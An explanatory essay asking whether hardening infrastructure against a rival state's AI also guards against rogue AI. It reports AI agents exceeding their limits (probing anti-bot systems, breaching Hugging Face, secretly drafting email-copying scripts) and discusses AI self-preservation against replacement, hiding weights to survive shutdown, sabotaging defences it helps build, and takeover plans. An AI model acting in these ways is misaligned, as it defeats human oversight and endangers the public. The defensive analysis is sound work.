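# Resilience against a rival state's AI as a hedge against misaligned or rogue AI

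## The two threats and what resilience means

Resilience to artificial intelligence (AI) is a society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm from AI systems, and to adapt afterwards. Its advocates urge governments to harden power grids and computer networks, build up defences against engineered disease and protect public debate from manipulation. Much of this advice is aimed at threats from foreign governments, since a hostile state gains less from using AI against a country that can withstand the attack. Researchers who worry about AI that nobody controls have reason to support the same measures. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes resilience as a "foundational, albeit overlooked" way to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse without recovery. According to the paper, work on AI safety has gone almost entirely into prevention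 and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

### Four cases

Dangerous AI can reach a country in four ways, which differ in where the system comes from and who, if anyone, gives it orders. The examples here follow much of the literature in treating the United States as the home country and China as the rival.

In the simplest case, a rival government directs the AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses from AI companies indicating that state-associated groups already use AI tools to assist in cyber operations. States could do serious damage before they had AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of cyberattacks that disabled electrical grids in Ukrainian cities and undermined Iran's nuclear infrastructure.

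A rival's AI may also escape the rival's control. The best public example so far came in October 2026, when an ad hoc research group called Swarmchasers described a fleet of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools and little supervision, running on a cloud platform of the Chinese company Tencent. The agents were trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. They tried to get round the anti-bot protections of Amap, a Chinese map service, and probed protected systems. According to Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots*, the researchers found no evidence that the agents reached private systems, and Tencent confirmed that the activity came from evaluations of third-party models. This is weak evidence of a foreign AI escaping control, since the known target was itself Chinese and no one reported damage. A Reuters review of more than 200 documents, published a few weeks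 earlier as The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, found no case of a Chinese agent independently escaping to the wider internet. It did find at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents deceived, replicated or pushed against their limits, mostly in controlled experiments.

Rogue AI can come from a country's own laboratories too. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Even training meant to make models more secure may cause such behaviour. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a smaller incident, in which one of its agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the cause was training meant to make models resist prompt injections,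 which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads.

The remaining threat is an AI inside a country's own defences that stops following instructions. The example here has to be hypothetical. Suppose a grid operator authorises an AI system to cut infected machines off from the network, and the system begins to cut off the engineers who supervise it. Bernardi and colleagues describe a slower path to a similar loss of control, in which institutions hand decisions to AI because it looks more efficient, even the decisions of military commanders, until people can no longer oversee the results. From the day it is deployed, a defensive AI has the access and permissions that an outside attacker would have to break in to get.

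### A rival's AI that escapes

The escaped foreign AI belongs to both threats. A rival built it, probably on the rival's own computers, but nobody there ordered what it is doing. If the Tencent agents had probed a power company in another country, the company's defenders would have seen suspicious traffic from a Chinese cloud provider and had to guess whether a government was responsible. A government that did order an attack could exploit the same doubt by calling it an accident.

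For the threatened country, the difference between a rival's AI and a rogue AI may matter less than it seems. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on national security and AI that far exceeds human ability, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a rival's project threatens other states' survival equally whether the rival loses control of it or keeps control of a powerful AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar assumption in its game-theoretic model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks. In the model, if the leader fails at alignment, the follower suffers the full harm of the resulting ruin too.

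The rival has reason to fear this outcome too. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), in The Korea Times, reports that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, warns of a self-accelerating trend in AI that could exceed human control. The response does depend on whether the rival government directed the attack or lost control of its AI. A government that directs an attack can call it off, so there is a point in threatening it or bargaining with it. A government whose AI has escaped may be unable to stop it, but might still help by sharing what it knows about the system, which an adversary in the middle of an attack would not do.

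### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control narrowly, as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, an AI must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a propensity to use that capability, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do.

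A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, though they may still be able to switch it off. A rogue AI acts outside anyone's control, whatever the cause. Researchers worry most about misalignment as the cause, but Bengio and colleagues note that a person could also design or instruct an AI to undermine control.

Others define loss of control more broadly. According to Hindustan Times, a September 2026 report by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI used the term for any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An agent that runs out of control for two days before engineers shut it down would meet the panel's definition but not the narrower one.

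The definition of loss of control determines what resilience can be expected to do. If control is by definition almost impossible to regain, resilience has to work early or limit how far the damage spreads. Under the panel's definition, recovery is an ordinary part of resilience. In February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face breach, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control in their strict sense. That judgement needs rereading in light of the breach.

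### Resilience and hardening

The opening definition of resilience also comes from Bengio and colleagues, who sort measures into four kinds. Resistance makes a shock less likely or less severe before it arrives. Absorption keeps critical functions going during the shock, recovery restores normal service, and adaptation changes the system so that the next shock does less damage. For example, a second login check helps a company resist cyberattacks. Dividing its network into sealed segments helps it absorb an intrusion, offline backups help it recover, and reporting the incident helps others adapt.

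Hardening is the part of resistance that makes a target more difficult to attack. Resistance also includes teaching the public about AI-generated media, which doesn't harden any particular target.

These functions depend on one another across sectors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, where the airports reopened fairly quickly but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. They also warn that there is little concrete evidence of how well most resilience measures work against AI. Many of their examples come from older hazards, so any claim that a measure will protect against AI, whether a state directs it or no one does, is partly an extrapolation.

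Resilience can also help a country withstand the measures used to stop a rogue AI, a use with no close parallel in ordinary war planning. The authorities might have to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure, which would itself do harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* therefore counts the ability to live through such containment measures as a distinct form of resilience. Authorities will hesitate to switch off networks that hospitals cannot function without, which gives the AI more time.

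### Avoid, defend, remedy

To identify where a society can intervene, Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Policies on the first two steps change which AI exists and who can get it. They call interventions at the later steps adaptation, meaning anything that reduces the expected damage without changing the AI or how widely it has spread.

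Bernardi and colleagues' running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails tailored to a company's staff. The company can make this harder by keeping employees' names and contact details private, which they class as avoidance. Defence applies when the emails arrive anyway. The company trains staff to recognise them and lets only a few people open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval. Remedy applies when the criminal gets in and steals, say, weapons designs to sell to a foreign state. If the company has planted false documents among the real ones, the buyer learns less.

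The criminal in this example is a person, but the framework also applies when no human is directing the AI. Bernardi and colleagues remark in a note that "operation" would be more general than "use", since some cases of lost control have no user. Limiting access to resources can stop an AI system as well as its operator. They also apply the framework to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. In that case, avoidance means regulating automation in high-stakes decisions, defence means requiring human oversight and audits, and remedy means having government agencies strip harmful AI decision-makers of their power. The remedy would work only if the agencies could still do this. Bernardi and colleagues offer the framework as an aid to brainstorming and do not claim that these measures would succeed.

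They define resilience a little differently from the definition above, as the capacity to keep adapting by identifying risks, working out responses, putting them in place and checking whether they helped. A country can have excellent backups and still lack that capacity if nobody notices when the threat changes.

### Denial and punishment

Avoidance can work in two ways, which Bernardi and colleagues match to terms from military strategy. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, for example by keeping staff addresses away from the phisher. Deterrence by punishment discourages it by threatening the attacker with penalties afterwards, as a credible prospect of prison does.

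Nuclear strategy is the standard case of punishment, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* sets out its logic in a short formula. A state considers a first strike. With probability π the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal and wins a prize worth V. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and inflicts damage D. The attacker pays a cost I in either event, and waiting is worth about zero because the status quo holds. Striking pays only if V exceeds the threshold

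V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

The threshold is 2I + D when the chance of success is one in two, and 10I + 9D when it is one in ten. The more likely and destructive the retaliation, the larger the prize would have to be. In the model, the threat of retaliation does not restrain a race to AGI, because the first state with an aligned AGI is assumed to dominate the others completely and leave them unable to strike back. If that assumption is wrong, retaliation could still be a deterrent.

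*Superintelligence Strategy* lists three dangers from advanced AI: rival states, people such as terrorists who might misuse it (“rogue actors”), and AI that escapes control. Its answer to the race between states is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which each power expects its rivals to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance through AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that this threat is credible because frontier AI needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They consider it the most likely path to dominance and a plausible path to losing control, so the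 threat of sabotage is meant to hold back both AI that obeys a rival and AI that has escaped the rival's control.

MAIM is the leading example of deterrence by threat, though it fits the word "punishment" imperfectly. Hendrycks and Khoja describe it as preemption and say that it does not depend on retaliation. Sabotage harms the rival state and also prevents its project from succeeding, which looks a good deal like denial. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues, who argue that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it has little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that escalating sabotage would push it towards less risky methods.

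*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sees merit in deterrence but warns of military escalation. It argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. This warning concerns the protection of AI projects themselves. Hardening a hospital or a water system does not reduce a rival's ability to disable a data centre, so a government could in principle pursue both MAIM and resilience.

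The two policies differ in what they require of the adversary. A threat of sabotage works only if the rival government understands it and can still stop its own project. A defence that denies success also discourages governments, but part of its effect does not depend on deterrence. For example, repairing a software flaw prevents both humans and AIs from exploiting it. People disagree about how much this helps against an AI that can find another flaw.

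The dispute is over whether the measures that protect a country against a rival state's AI also protect it against a misaligned or rogue AI. If they do, the second question is whether this overlap makes resilience uniquely robust, meaning that no alternative policy does acceptably well across as many possible futures.

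## The view that one set of defences serves against both threats

An AI can harm a country only by reaching something that people there depend on. The case for double use rests on the idea that the routes are much the same whether a foreign government gave the order or nobody did. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Any attacker must use some channel of harm, a route by which it does damage, such as a software flaw, a pathogen or persuasion.
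2. The channels open to a rival state's AI and to a rogue AI largely coincide.
3. A defence that works on a channel does not depend on who is attacking.
4. So most defences against a rival state's AI also protect against a rogue AI.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from how little defenders know when an attack begins. An engineer who finds an intruder in a control system can't tell who sent it, if anyone did. If premise 3 is right, she doesn't need to know before she acts, and her government doesn't need to decide which threat is likelier before it pays for the defence.

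Any defence works against attackers up to a certain strength, so the premises show only that a defence able to stop a state's AI will also stop a rogue AI with similar abilities and access. A rogue AI that is much stronger, or already inside the defended system, may get through.

### A water utility that runs by hand

An imaginary town's water utility controls its pumps, valves and chlorine dosing through software. The town fears a foreign cyberattack, so it pays for the ability to run the system without the software. Staff can start the pumps from switches on the machines, turn the main valves with a wheel, measure out chlorine by hand and test the water with a kit. Every spring they disconnect the control network and supply the town this way for three days.

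The claim that any attacker must use some channel is close to true by definition, since anything the attacker does counts as one. To cut off or poison the town's water, an AI could break into the control software, tamper with chemical deliveries, trick the staff into doing the damage themselves or cut the power to the pumps. The practical worry is that defenders will overlook a channel. Running the pumps by hand helps with part of this worry. Attacks that end in the control network fail once it no longer controls the pumps, so the staff don't have to guess which software flaw an AI will find. The town still needs chlorine, electricity and people who can tell a real instruction from a forged one.

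A state's AI and a rogue AI would probably both try stolen passwords, unpatched software and deceptive emails to staff. However, they may attack for different reasons and so choose different targets. A state at war might cut off a town's water to put pressure on the government. In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023), an advocate of putting defensive technology first, explains the idea of instrumental convergence, which is that a superintelligent AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gather resources and ensure its own safety. Such an AI has more use for data centres, money and electricity than for a town's reservoir, though it might still attack the reservoir to disable people who could switch it off. A country that hardens only what it expects a foreign enemy to hit could therefore fail to protect the targets that matter most to a rogue AI.

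An AI that already runs the pumps and stops following instructions is a harder case because it doesn't need to break in. Staff can still run the pumps by hand if they can take control physically, without relying on the AI to hand it over. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher similarly proposes that people at power stations and grids keep a physical means of rapid shutdown that no one can bypass by cyber means alone, and that restarting require two people to authenticate in person.

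He also separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI deliberately undermines people, from accidental loss of control, in which no system is trying to. In the accidental case, people may depend on AI for so long that they forget how to run essential services, or AI systems may interact too fast for anyone to step in. The utility's spring exercise helps even without an attacker, because it keeps the staff in practice.

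The premise that a defence works regardless of who is attacking holds well for a hand-turned valve, but not for a defence built around a particular enemy. For example, a list of internet addresses that Chinese military hackers have used would not protect the utility from a rogue AI running on rented computers in Ohio.

How long a defence has to last also depends on who is attacking. Wars end, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that a rogue AI could survive a shutdown by hiding copies of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on ordinary people's devices. A small program could monitor the news and restart the AI once the authorities relaxed. The utility, which has practised working offline for only three days, might then be unable to reconnect safely for months. A town preparing for both threats would need the same valves and switches as one preparing only for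 war, but more staff and a much larger stock of chlorine.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin calls his approach defensive acceleration, or d/acc. The "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. "Differential" means that society should speed up technologies that favour defenders more than those that favour attackers. A year after the first essay, Buterin (2025) wrote in *d/acc* that the aim is safety that does not assume "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". This turns the third premise into a design rule that the builder of a defence should assume the attacker could be anyone, including whoever currently looks trustworthy.

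In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose podcast often covers AI risk, Buterin divided defences into those in the world of atoms and those in the world of bits. The first group includes physical defence at the large scale and biodefence at the small scale. The second includes cyber defence, which protects computers, and information defence, which protects people's judgement.

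Physical defence includes weapons, but he is wary of them because an engineer who builds weapons for one war may find a year later that the relevant war is a completely different one. He is more enthusiastic about what he calls survival and resilience technologies, such as solar power for every home and village and the capacity to grow food locally. According to projections he has seen, broken supply chains would cause most of the deaths in a serious nuclear war, rather than blast or radiation. The town's water utility would fit this programme well, especially if it had its own solar panels.

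The preference for decentralisation comes from history as much as from technology. Buterin's example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it keep a liberal system of government while Nazi-held territory surrounded it. He thinks free societies do better where defence is easy, and that people end up under whoever is strongest where attack is easy. He also argues that a central authority is often the source of danger. During Covid, he writes, the World Health Organization did not acknowledge for years that the disease was airborne. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he doubts that anyone can choose one player and rely on it to stay both good and dominant. A defence with a single operator protects people only while that operator is competent and well disposed, and while nobody else, human or AI, has taken it over.

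D/acc differs most clearly from ordinary security policy in wanting, as Buterin (2025) puts it in *My response to AI 2027*, to "armor the sheep" more and hunt down the wolves less. Hunting every wolf would require a single dominant power to watch everyone, which rival states would not accept. A powerful AI could also subvert such a surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that hunting the wolves is sometimes the only option, since societies deal with murder by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour.

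Whether armour is practical depends on the target. A town can reasonably fit wheels to its main valves, but giving a whole population body armour would be absurd. Armour built against a state's AI is also easier to reuse against a rogue one than methods of hunting attackers are. An intelligence agency tracking a foreign ministry's hackers relies on informants, intercepted orders and knowledge of the people involved, but a rogue AI may have no people behind it and no orders to intercept.

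In *d/acc*, Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from people working on AI safety, who argued that good defences may take half a century to build, while AGI could be three years away and superintelligence another three after that. He doesn't claim that defences alone are enough, and part of his answer is legal liability. Besides the people who build and use AI, he would hold liable the owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over, for example by hacking, and uses to do catastrophic harm. Owners would then have a reason to secure their equipment without knowing which AI might try to take it over.

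Under this approach, the town's utility would pay if an AI hijacked its pumps and killed people, but a small utility couldn't pay for a catastrophe. Buterin says equipment owners are more certain to have money than individual AI users, though this is truer of a cloud company than of a town.

If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. One option is to make industrial AI chips stop working unless three international bodies sign a new authorisation each week. He treats this slowdown as a way to gain time to prepare.

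### Whether everyone else stands still

Buterin's fullest case for defence against a rogue AI is his reply to "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, the United States races China to build superhuman AI, and the resulting system, Consensus-1, is misaligned. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, then triggers them with a chemical spray, killing almost everyone.

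Buterin objects that the leading AI in this scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities stay roughly where they were. He finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of the scenario, in which cancer and even ageing are cured by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories and solar farms by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. He makes similar arguments about hacking and mass persuasion, and concludes that none of the three guarantees the AI victory.

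He doesn't predict an easy human win either. An all-out biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, he writes, and he calls his own arguments speculative. They also depend on three conditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and they are not all puppets of the leading AI.
- The leading AI cannot hack every country's or city's defences at once.
- It does not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

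These conditions concern who controls the defences, which the argument by premises leaves out. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post, abramdemski, argues that in the world of "AI 2027" the new defensive technologies would come from AI, and the best AIs are allied with one another. They could fail to produce a technology that stood in the way of a takeover, or produce a poor version. Tom Davidson, another commenter, replies that this sabotage might expose them. A company could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defences, compare their list with the AI's, and treat a glaring omission as a sign of misalignment. But Davidson thinks a company is unlikely to go to so much trouble.

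The objection is right that a misaligned AI from a country's own laboratory might write that country's security software, whereas a rival's AI normally would not. The town's valve wheels are safe from this problem because people made them without an AI's help, but its control software may not be if an AI wrote the latest update. The premise that a defence works regardless of the attacker needs an exception for any defence that the attacker helped to build.

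There is also the question of whether the second-strongest AI will stay close enough to the strongest to be useful. Buterin raised this doubt himself in the 80,000 Hours interview. If every AI's capability grows exponentially at the same rate, he said, the ratios between them stay fixed, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. A simple model illustrates the difference. Let x stand for an AI's capability and suppose that it grows at a rate

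dx/dt = kx

where k is the same constant for everyone. An AI that starts 10 per cent ahead then stays 10 per cent ahead. Suppose instead that more capable AI also speeds up its own improvement, so that

dx/dt = kx²

When the follower is five times as capable as at the start, the leader is 83 per cent ahead of it. When the follower is ten times as capable as at the start, the leader is eleven times as capable as the follower. In what Buterin calls the worst case, one AI finds a sudden improvement, uses it to find all the others first and takes over everything. In his July 2025 essay, he accepts that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. He therefore wants AI capabilities to spread and regards a race by American laboratories to beat China as a danger. A security hawk who supports hardening to help America win that race agrees with him on little beyond protecting the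 water utility.

### Deterring a rogue AI

The argument by premises concerns protection. Governments also value defences because they discourage attacks, and this benefit may not carry over so well. An attacker can compare what it expects from attacking with what it expects from holding back. Suppose that success would be worth G to it, failure would cost it L, and its position if it does nothing is worth S. If it puts its chance of success at p, it gains by attacking only when

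pG − (1 − p)L > S

which means that p must exceed

p* = (S + L) / (G + L)

Threatening retaliation raises L, while denial, which includes most resilience measures, lowers p. An attacker that doesn't reason this way may ignore both, but the formula shows what the attacker must believe for each policy to deter it.

The threat of retaliation works only if the attacker fears losing something. A government has cities, an army and its hold on power to lose. A rogue AI may also have something to lose, such as its computers, if Buterin is right that almost any goal would lead it to seek resources and safety. But an AI with copies in many places loses little when people destroy one of them.

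A more basic difficulty is that a threat deters only if the target is treated better for holding back. A state that does not attack can expect others to leave it alone, but people would try to shut down a rogue AI as soon as they found it, whether or not it had attacked. The threat of a shutdown therefore gives it no reason to hold back. A government could promise to leave a cooperative AI running, but each side would have reason to doubt the other. Thane Ruthenis, a commenter under Kokotajlo's post, argues that humans could not make a genuine deal with a superintelligence, since they could neither enforce it nor check whether the AI meant to keep it.

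Denial requires less of the attacker, which needs only to estimate its chances of success. Buterin relies on this when he argues that human defences don't have to guarantee a clean victory. He writes that a high probability of an attack partly failing would strongly discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position. Such an AI has a high S in the formula. If G is 100, L is 20 and S is 70, the AI needs a 75 per cent chance of success before an attack is worth making, so defences that cut its chance from 90 to 60 per cent would deter it.

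*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* reaches a similar conclusion by considering how an AI would plan a takeover. Good security engineering removes the attacks that are certain to work, so an AI that wants to take over has to rely on methods that may fail or give it away, such as persuading people to help. A takeover that depends on several such steps is harder to plan. If a plan has five independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, the whole plan has about a 33 per cent chance.

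Gruetzemacher adds that the threat to contain the AI by cutting networks or power must be credible. Officials' reluctance to cut off essential services makes it less so. A town that can run its water by hand makes the threat more credible, even to an AI with no interest in the town. He limits the claim to adversarial cases. If agents like those that probed a map service for the entrance to Chengdu Zoo ended up in the utility's network, they would be carrying out a task and would have no takeover plan to abandon.

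An AI that expects its developers to replace it is much harder to deter. Gruetzemacher notes that an AI which knows it will soon be replaced, perhaps by a better aligned model that would not serve its goals, may take significant risks. Holding back is then almost as bad for it as failing. If S falls to −14 and the other values stay the same, the threshold drops from 75 per cent to 5 per cent. If replacement is exactly as bad for the AI as failure, the threshold is zero and any chance of success is worth taking. Defences that would deter a secure government or AI would not deter an AI that expects replacement. AI companies replace their models often, so a misaligned model could routinely face this situation.

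Hardening a country's defences can raise the risk of attack while the work is still under way. A rogue AI or rival state that knows the country will be much better protected in five years has a reason to strike now. However, an AI that strikes early will probably be weaker than one that waits, so people will have a better chance of beating it.

Even denial requires the attacker to know about the defences and believe they work. High spending is poor evidence that they do. The United States has run BioWatch, a network of air samplers meant to detect biological attacks, for about two decades, and its value remains in doubt. The most convincing evidence is detailed, and details help an attacker. If the water utility publishes the results of its spring exercise, an attacker learns that the town can last three days without its software, but also that the eastern pumping station nearly failed on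 the second night. If the utility keeps the results secret, it is just as well protected but deters nobody.

An attacker that does believe the defences work may attack something else. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union responded to missile defences with decoys and with missiles that carried several warheads. AI could switch targets, for example from the town's water to its electricity, more cheaply than the superpowers could adapt their missiles, because it is useful for so many kinds of attack. This is a reason to harden several targets together, whoever the attacker is.

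Each side also lacks information about the other, and the gap is wider with a rogue AI. Governments study one another through spies, diplomats and years of past behaviour, and they can send private warnings. A rogue AI might know a country's defences very well, especially if it helped design them, while the country does not know the AI exists and so cannot warn it. If no attack came, officials could not tell whether their defences had deterred a rogue AI or there had never been one.

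## The view that resilience helps only against moderately capable AI

Valves that turn by hand will keep a town's water running if an AI takes over the control software, but they won't help if the AI harms the town in a way that nobody there has thought of. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should build superintelligence, by which they mean AI that outperforms all human experts and institutions by a wide margin in nearly every field. They think unforeseen attacks would defeat almost any attempt to harden the world against such an AI.

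Yudkowsky and Soares's objection applies to any sufficiently capable AI, whoever controls it. A rival government's superintelligence would get past the same defences as a rogue one, though people could at least bargain with the government. If they are right, hardening protects against both threats only while AI is moderately capable, meaning that it equals or somewhat exceeds human experts in some fields but organised human defenders can still beat it.

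### Channels nobody has thought of

The book includes a story about a rogue AI called Sable. On the companion website, in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider what people could do with more time. Governments could require every DNA synthesis laboratory to check that it isn't making anything known to be dangerous. A huge effort on internet security could leave an AI fewer places to hide its code.

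They doubt that this would help much against an adversary smarter than people. If American laboratories refused an order, one abroad might accept it for a high enough price. A simple blacklist would cover only known viruses, and a clever AI might fool a more sophisticated check. They cite the US telephone network as an example of how far real security falls short, since foreign spies can listen to officials' calls through weaknesses that regulators are struggling to fix.

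Better laws and more money could fix some of this. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even complete success would make no difference in the long run, because any channel a superintelligence can use to do good is one it can also use to do harm. Suppose a company keeps its AI off the internet and only lets it answer chemists' questions about new drugs. If the advice is good enough to cure diseases, the chemists will start to follow it without fully understanding it. The AI could then propose a drug whose worst effect appears only after the trials have ended.

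They suggest that a rogue superintelligence that found the obvious routes closed might start a religion, or buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory. They think it would most likely use a channel that people today can't anticipate. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post about Vitalik Buterin's essay, abramdemski makes the same objection to Buterin, arguing that whatever method a misaligned superintelligence chose would probably be better than any plan people could think of.

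Yudkowsky and Soares accept that fairly simple AI could help with hardening by finding and patching many superficial flaws. But they say an AI that could overhaul the whole internet so thoroughly that a superintelligence found no gap would almost surely be dangerous itself. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines an AI that hacks into every data centre on Earth, improves the security of each and then deletes itself. People would have been relying on that AI not to crush all its competitors, which it could have done.

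The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, thinks this framing of the task is misleading, because many people and AI systems could each make small improvements without any of them needing the power to secure the world alone. This answers the worry about handing so much power to one AI, but it doesn't show that a thousand weaker systems would find the flaws a superintelligence would find.

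### Time to use a channel

It is hard to deny that some channel always remains, since an AI that people use for anything at all has some effect on them. But the channel may be of little use to the AI, which would have to find it, prepare to use it and finish before people stop it. A new religion, for example, may need years to attract enough followers to matter. A secret laboratory needs robots, chemicals and electricity, and any of the people who supply them might notice something odd.

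A simple model separates the two claims. Suppose a plan takes n months to prepare and that each month the defenders have a chance d of discovering it, independently of the other months. The chance that the AI finishes its preparations undiscovered is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If the chance of detection each month, d, is 10 per cent, a twelve-month plan has a 28 per cent chance of staying hidden and a three-month plan has a 73 per cent chance. If the AI hides well enough to lower d to 1 per cent, the twelve-month plan's chance rises to 89 per cent. Monitoring raises d, and closing the quick routes raises n, the number of months a plan takes. A superintelligence would try to lower both, and it could discard any plan that looked too slow or too visible. The model assumes that people who discover a plan can still stop it, which may not be true in the plan's last month.

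Nobody can estimate either number for a channel that nobody has thought of. It might take an hour to exploit, or ten years. The argument from unknown channels is therefore hard to refute but also hard to test. Gavin Runeblade, another commenter on the same thread, suspects that debates about how an AI might attack are really disagreements about how much smarter than humans it would be, which seems right. Someone who pictures the AI as a brilliant team of human criminals will expect it to need months and make mistakes, unlike someone who pictures a mind as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's.

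### A six-month lead

Kokotajlo's argument relies less on unknown channels. He agrees with Buterin that careful preparation could foil any particular attack by force, including one with biological weapons, and that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could deploy the countermeasures quickly enough. He also suspects that real events would be messier than those in "AI 2027", perhaps more like a war than one clean strike. But he doubts that the friendly rival will exist. He imagines that in the scenario's 2028, the leading companies absorb their competitors, partner with them or drive them out of business. Almost all new technology then comes from the AIs of one American and one Chinese company, and both sets of AIs are misaligned.

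Even if another rival survives, it may be too far behind. Kokotajlo expects AI to be advancing so quickly by then that a six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome, because the stronger AI might find a strategy the defenders had missed or undermine their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would need an aligned AI. He expects aligning an AI to delay a company by more than three months, so a company with an aligned AI would tend to have fallen behind.

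Tom Davidson replies that an AI takeover and the broad rollout of physical infrastructure would both take years, so a six-month delay seems fine. If so, a world where only one laboratory solves alignment is safer than it looks, even if that laboratory isn't the leader. He also sees this as a reason against merging the companies into a single AGI project.

Whether six months matters depends on the kind of attack, as some invented numbers make clear. In month 0, a misaligned AI becomes able to plan three attacks, any of which would be enough for a takeover. In month 6, a friendly AI becomes able to plan the defences. If the attacker then needs A months to prepare and the defenders need D months, the defence is ready in time when

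6 + D < A

| Attack and defence | Attacker needs | Defenders need | Defence ready | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot army against a defending army | 36 months | 24 months | Month 30 | Yes, by six months |
| An engineered pathogen against air filters in most buildings | 12 months | 24 months | Month 30 | No, and it would be late even without the lag |
| A new software attack against a patch | 1 month | Half a month | Month 6.5 | No, but it would be in time without the lag |

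The lag changes the outcome only if the attacker needs more time than the defenders, but less than six months more. Davidson's reply works for the robot army, and Kokotajlo's worry is justified for the software attack. For the pathogen, building one laboratory takes less time than installing millions of air filters, so a friendly AI that kept pace with the leader wouldn't solve the problem. Starting earlier would, and people could begin before month 0 because they don't need advanced AI to fit air filters. With these numbers, they would have to begin more than a year before.

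The attacker can also choose the quickest attack that nobody has blocked. Having the defending army ready with six months to spare doesn't help if the software attack succeeds in month 1. A stronger AI may slow the defenders down too, by sabotaging defences it helps to build or persuading officials to delay them. Kokotajlo expects the leading AI in his scenario to be superhuman at politics. If its lobbying delayed the defending army by a year, the army would be ready in month 42, six months too late.

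He also thinks that protecting infrastructure is too modest a goal. In his example, France makes its power grid and networks resistant to superintelligent hacking but still has to beat a force of robots and drones built in the United States and China, the world's two largest economies. If there are several AIs and all are misaligned, France may have no friendly AI to defend it. Lukas Finnveden thinks the misaligned AIs would probably be able and willing to cooperate against humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asks why they wouldn't cooperate with some group of humans instead, since a single defector could expose the rest.

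Yudkowsky, who commented before reading Buterin's essay, asks why, if defensive AI should always stay ahead of destructive AI, nobody has already built an AI that can talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. He adds that even after Covid, laboratories continued gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or dangerous in order to study them. His examples suggest that the defenders in the table might not start in month 6 even if they could. Kokotajlo invited Buterin to write his own version of "AI 2027" in which the defences succeed, and predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who builds the defensive tools, and when, before the leading AI can undermine them.

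### Weaker AIs that act early

A misaligned AI might attack long before it is superintelligent. Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, compare a patient takeover with what they call a "blitz". In the patient version, an AI makes itself useful throughout the economy, hides its aims, gathers resources and strikes once it is sure of winning. In the blitz, an AI attacks during or soon after its development, when it might be superhuman at hacking, for example, but only about as good as a person at long-term planning. It might disrupt power and banking, try to have someone synthesise a known pathogen and blackmail people for money. It would probably aim to cause enough chaos to survive and then gather resources.

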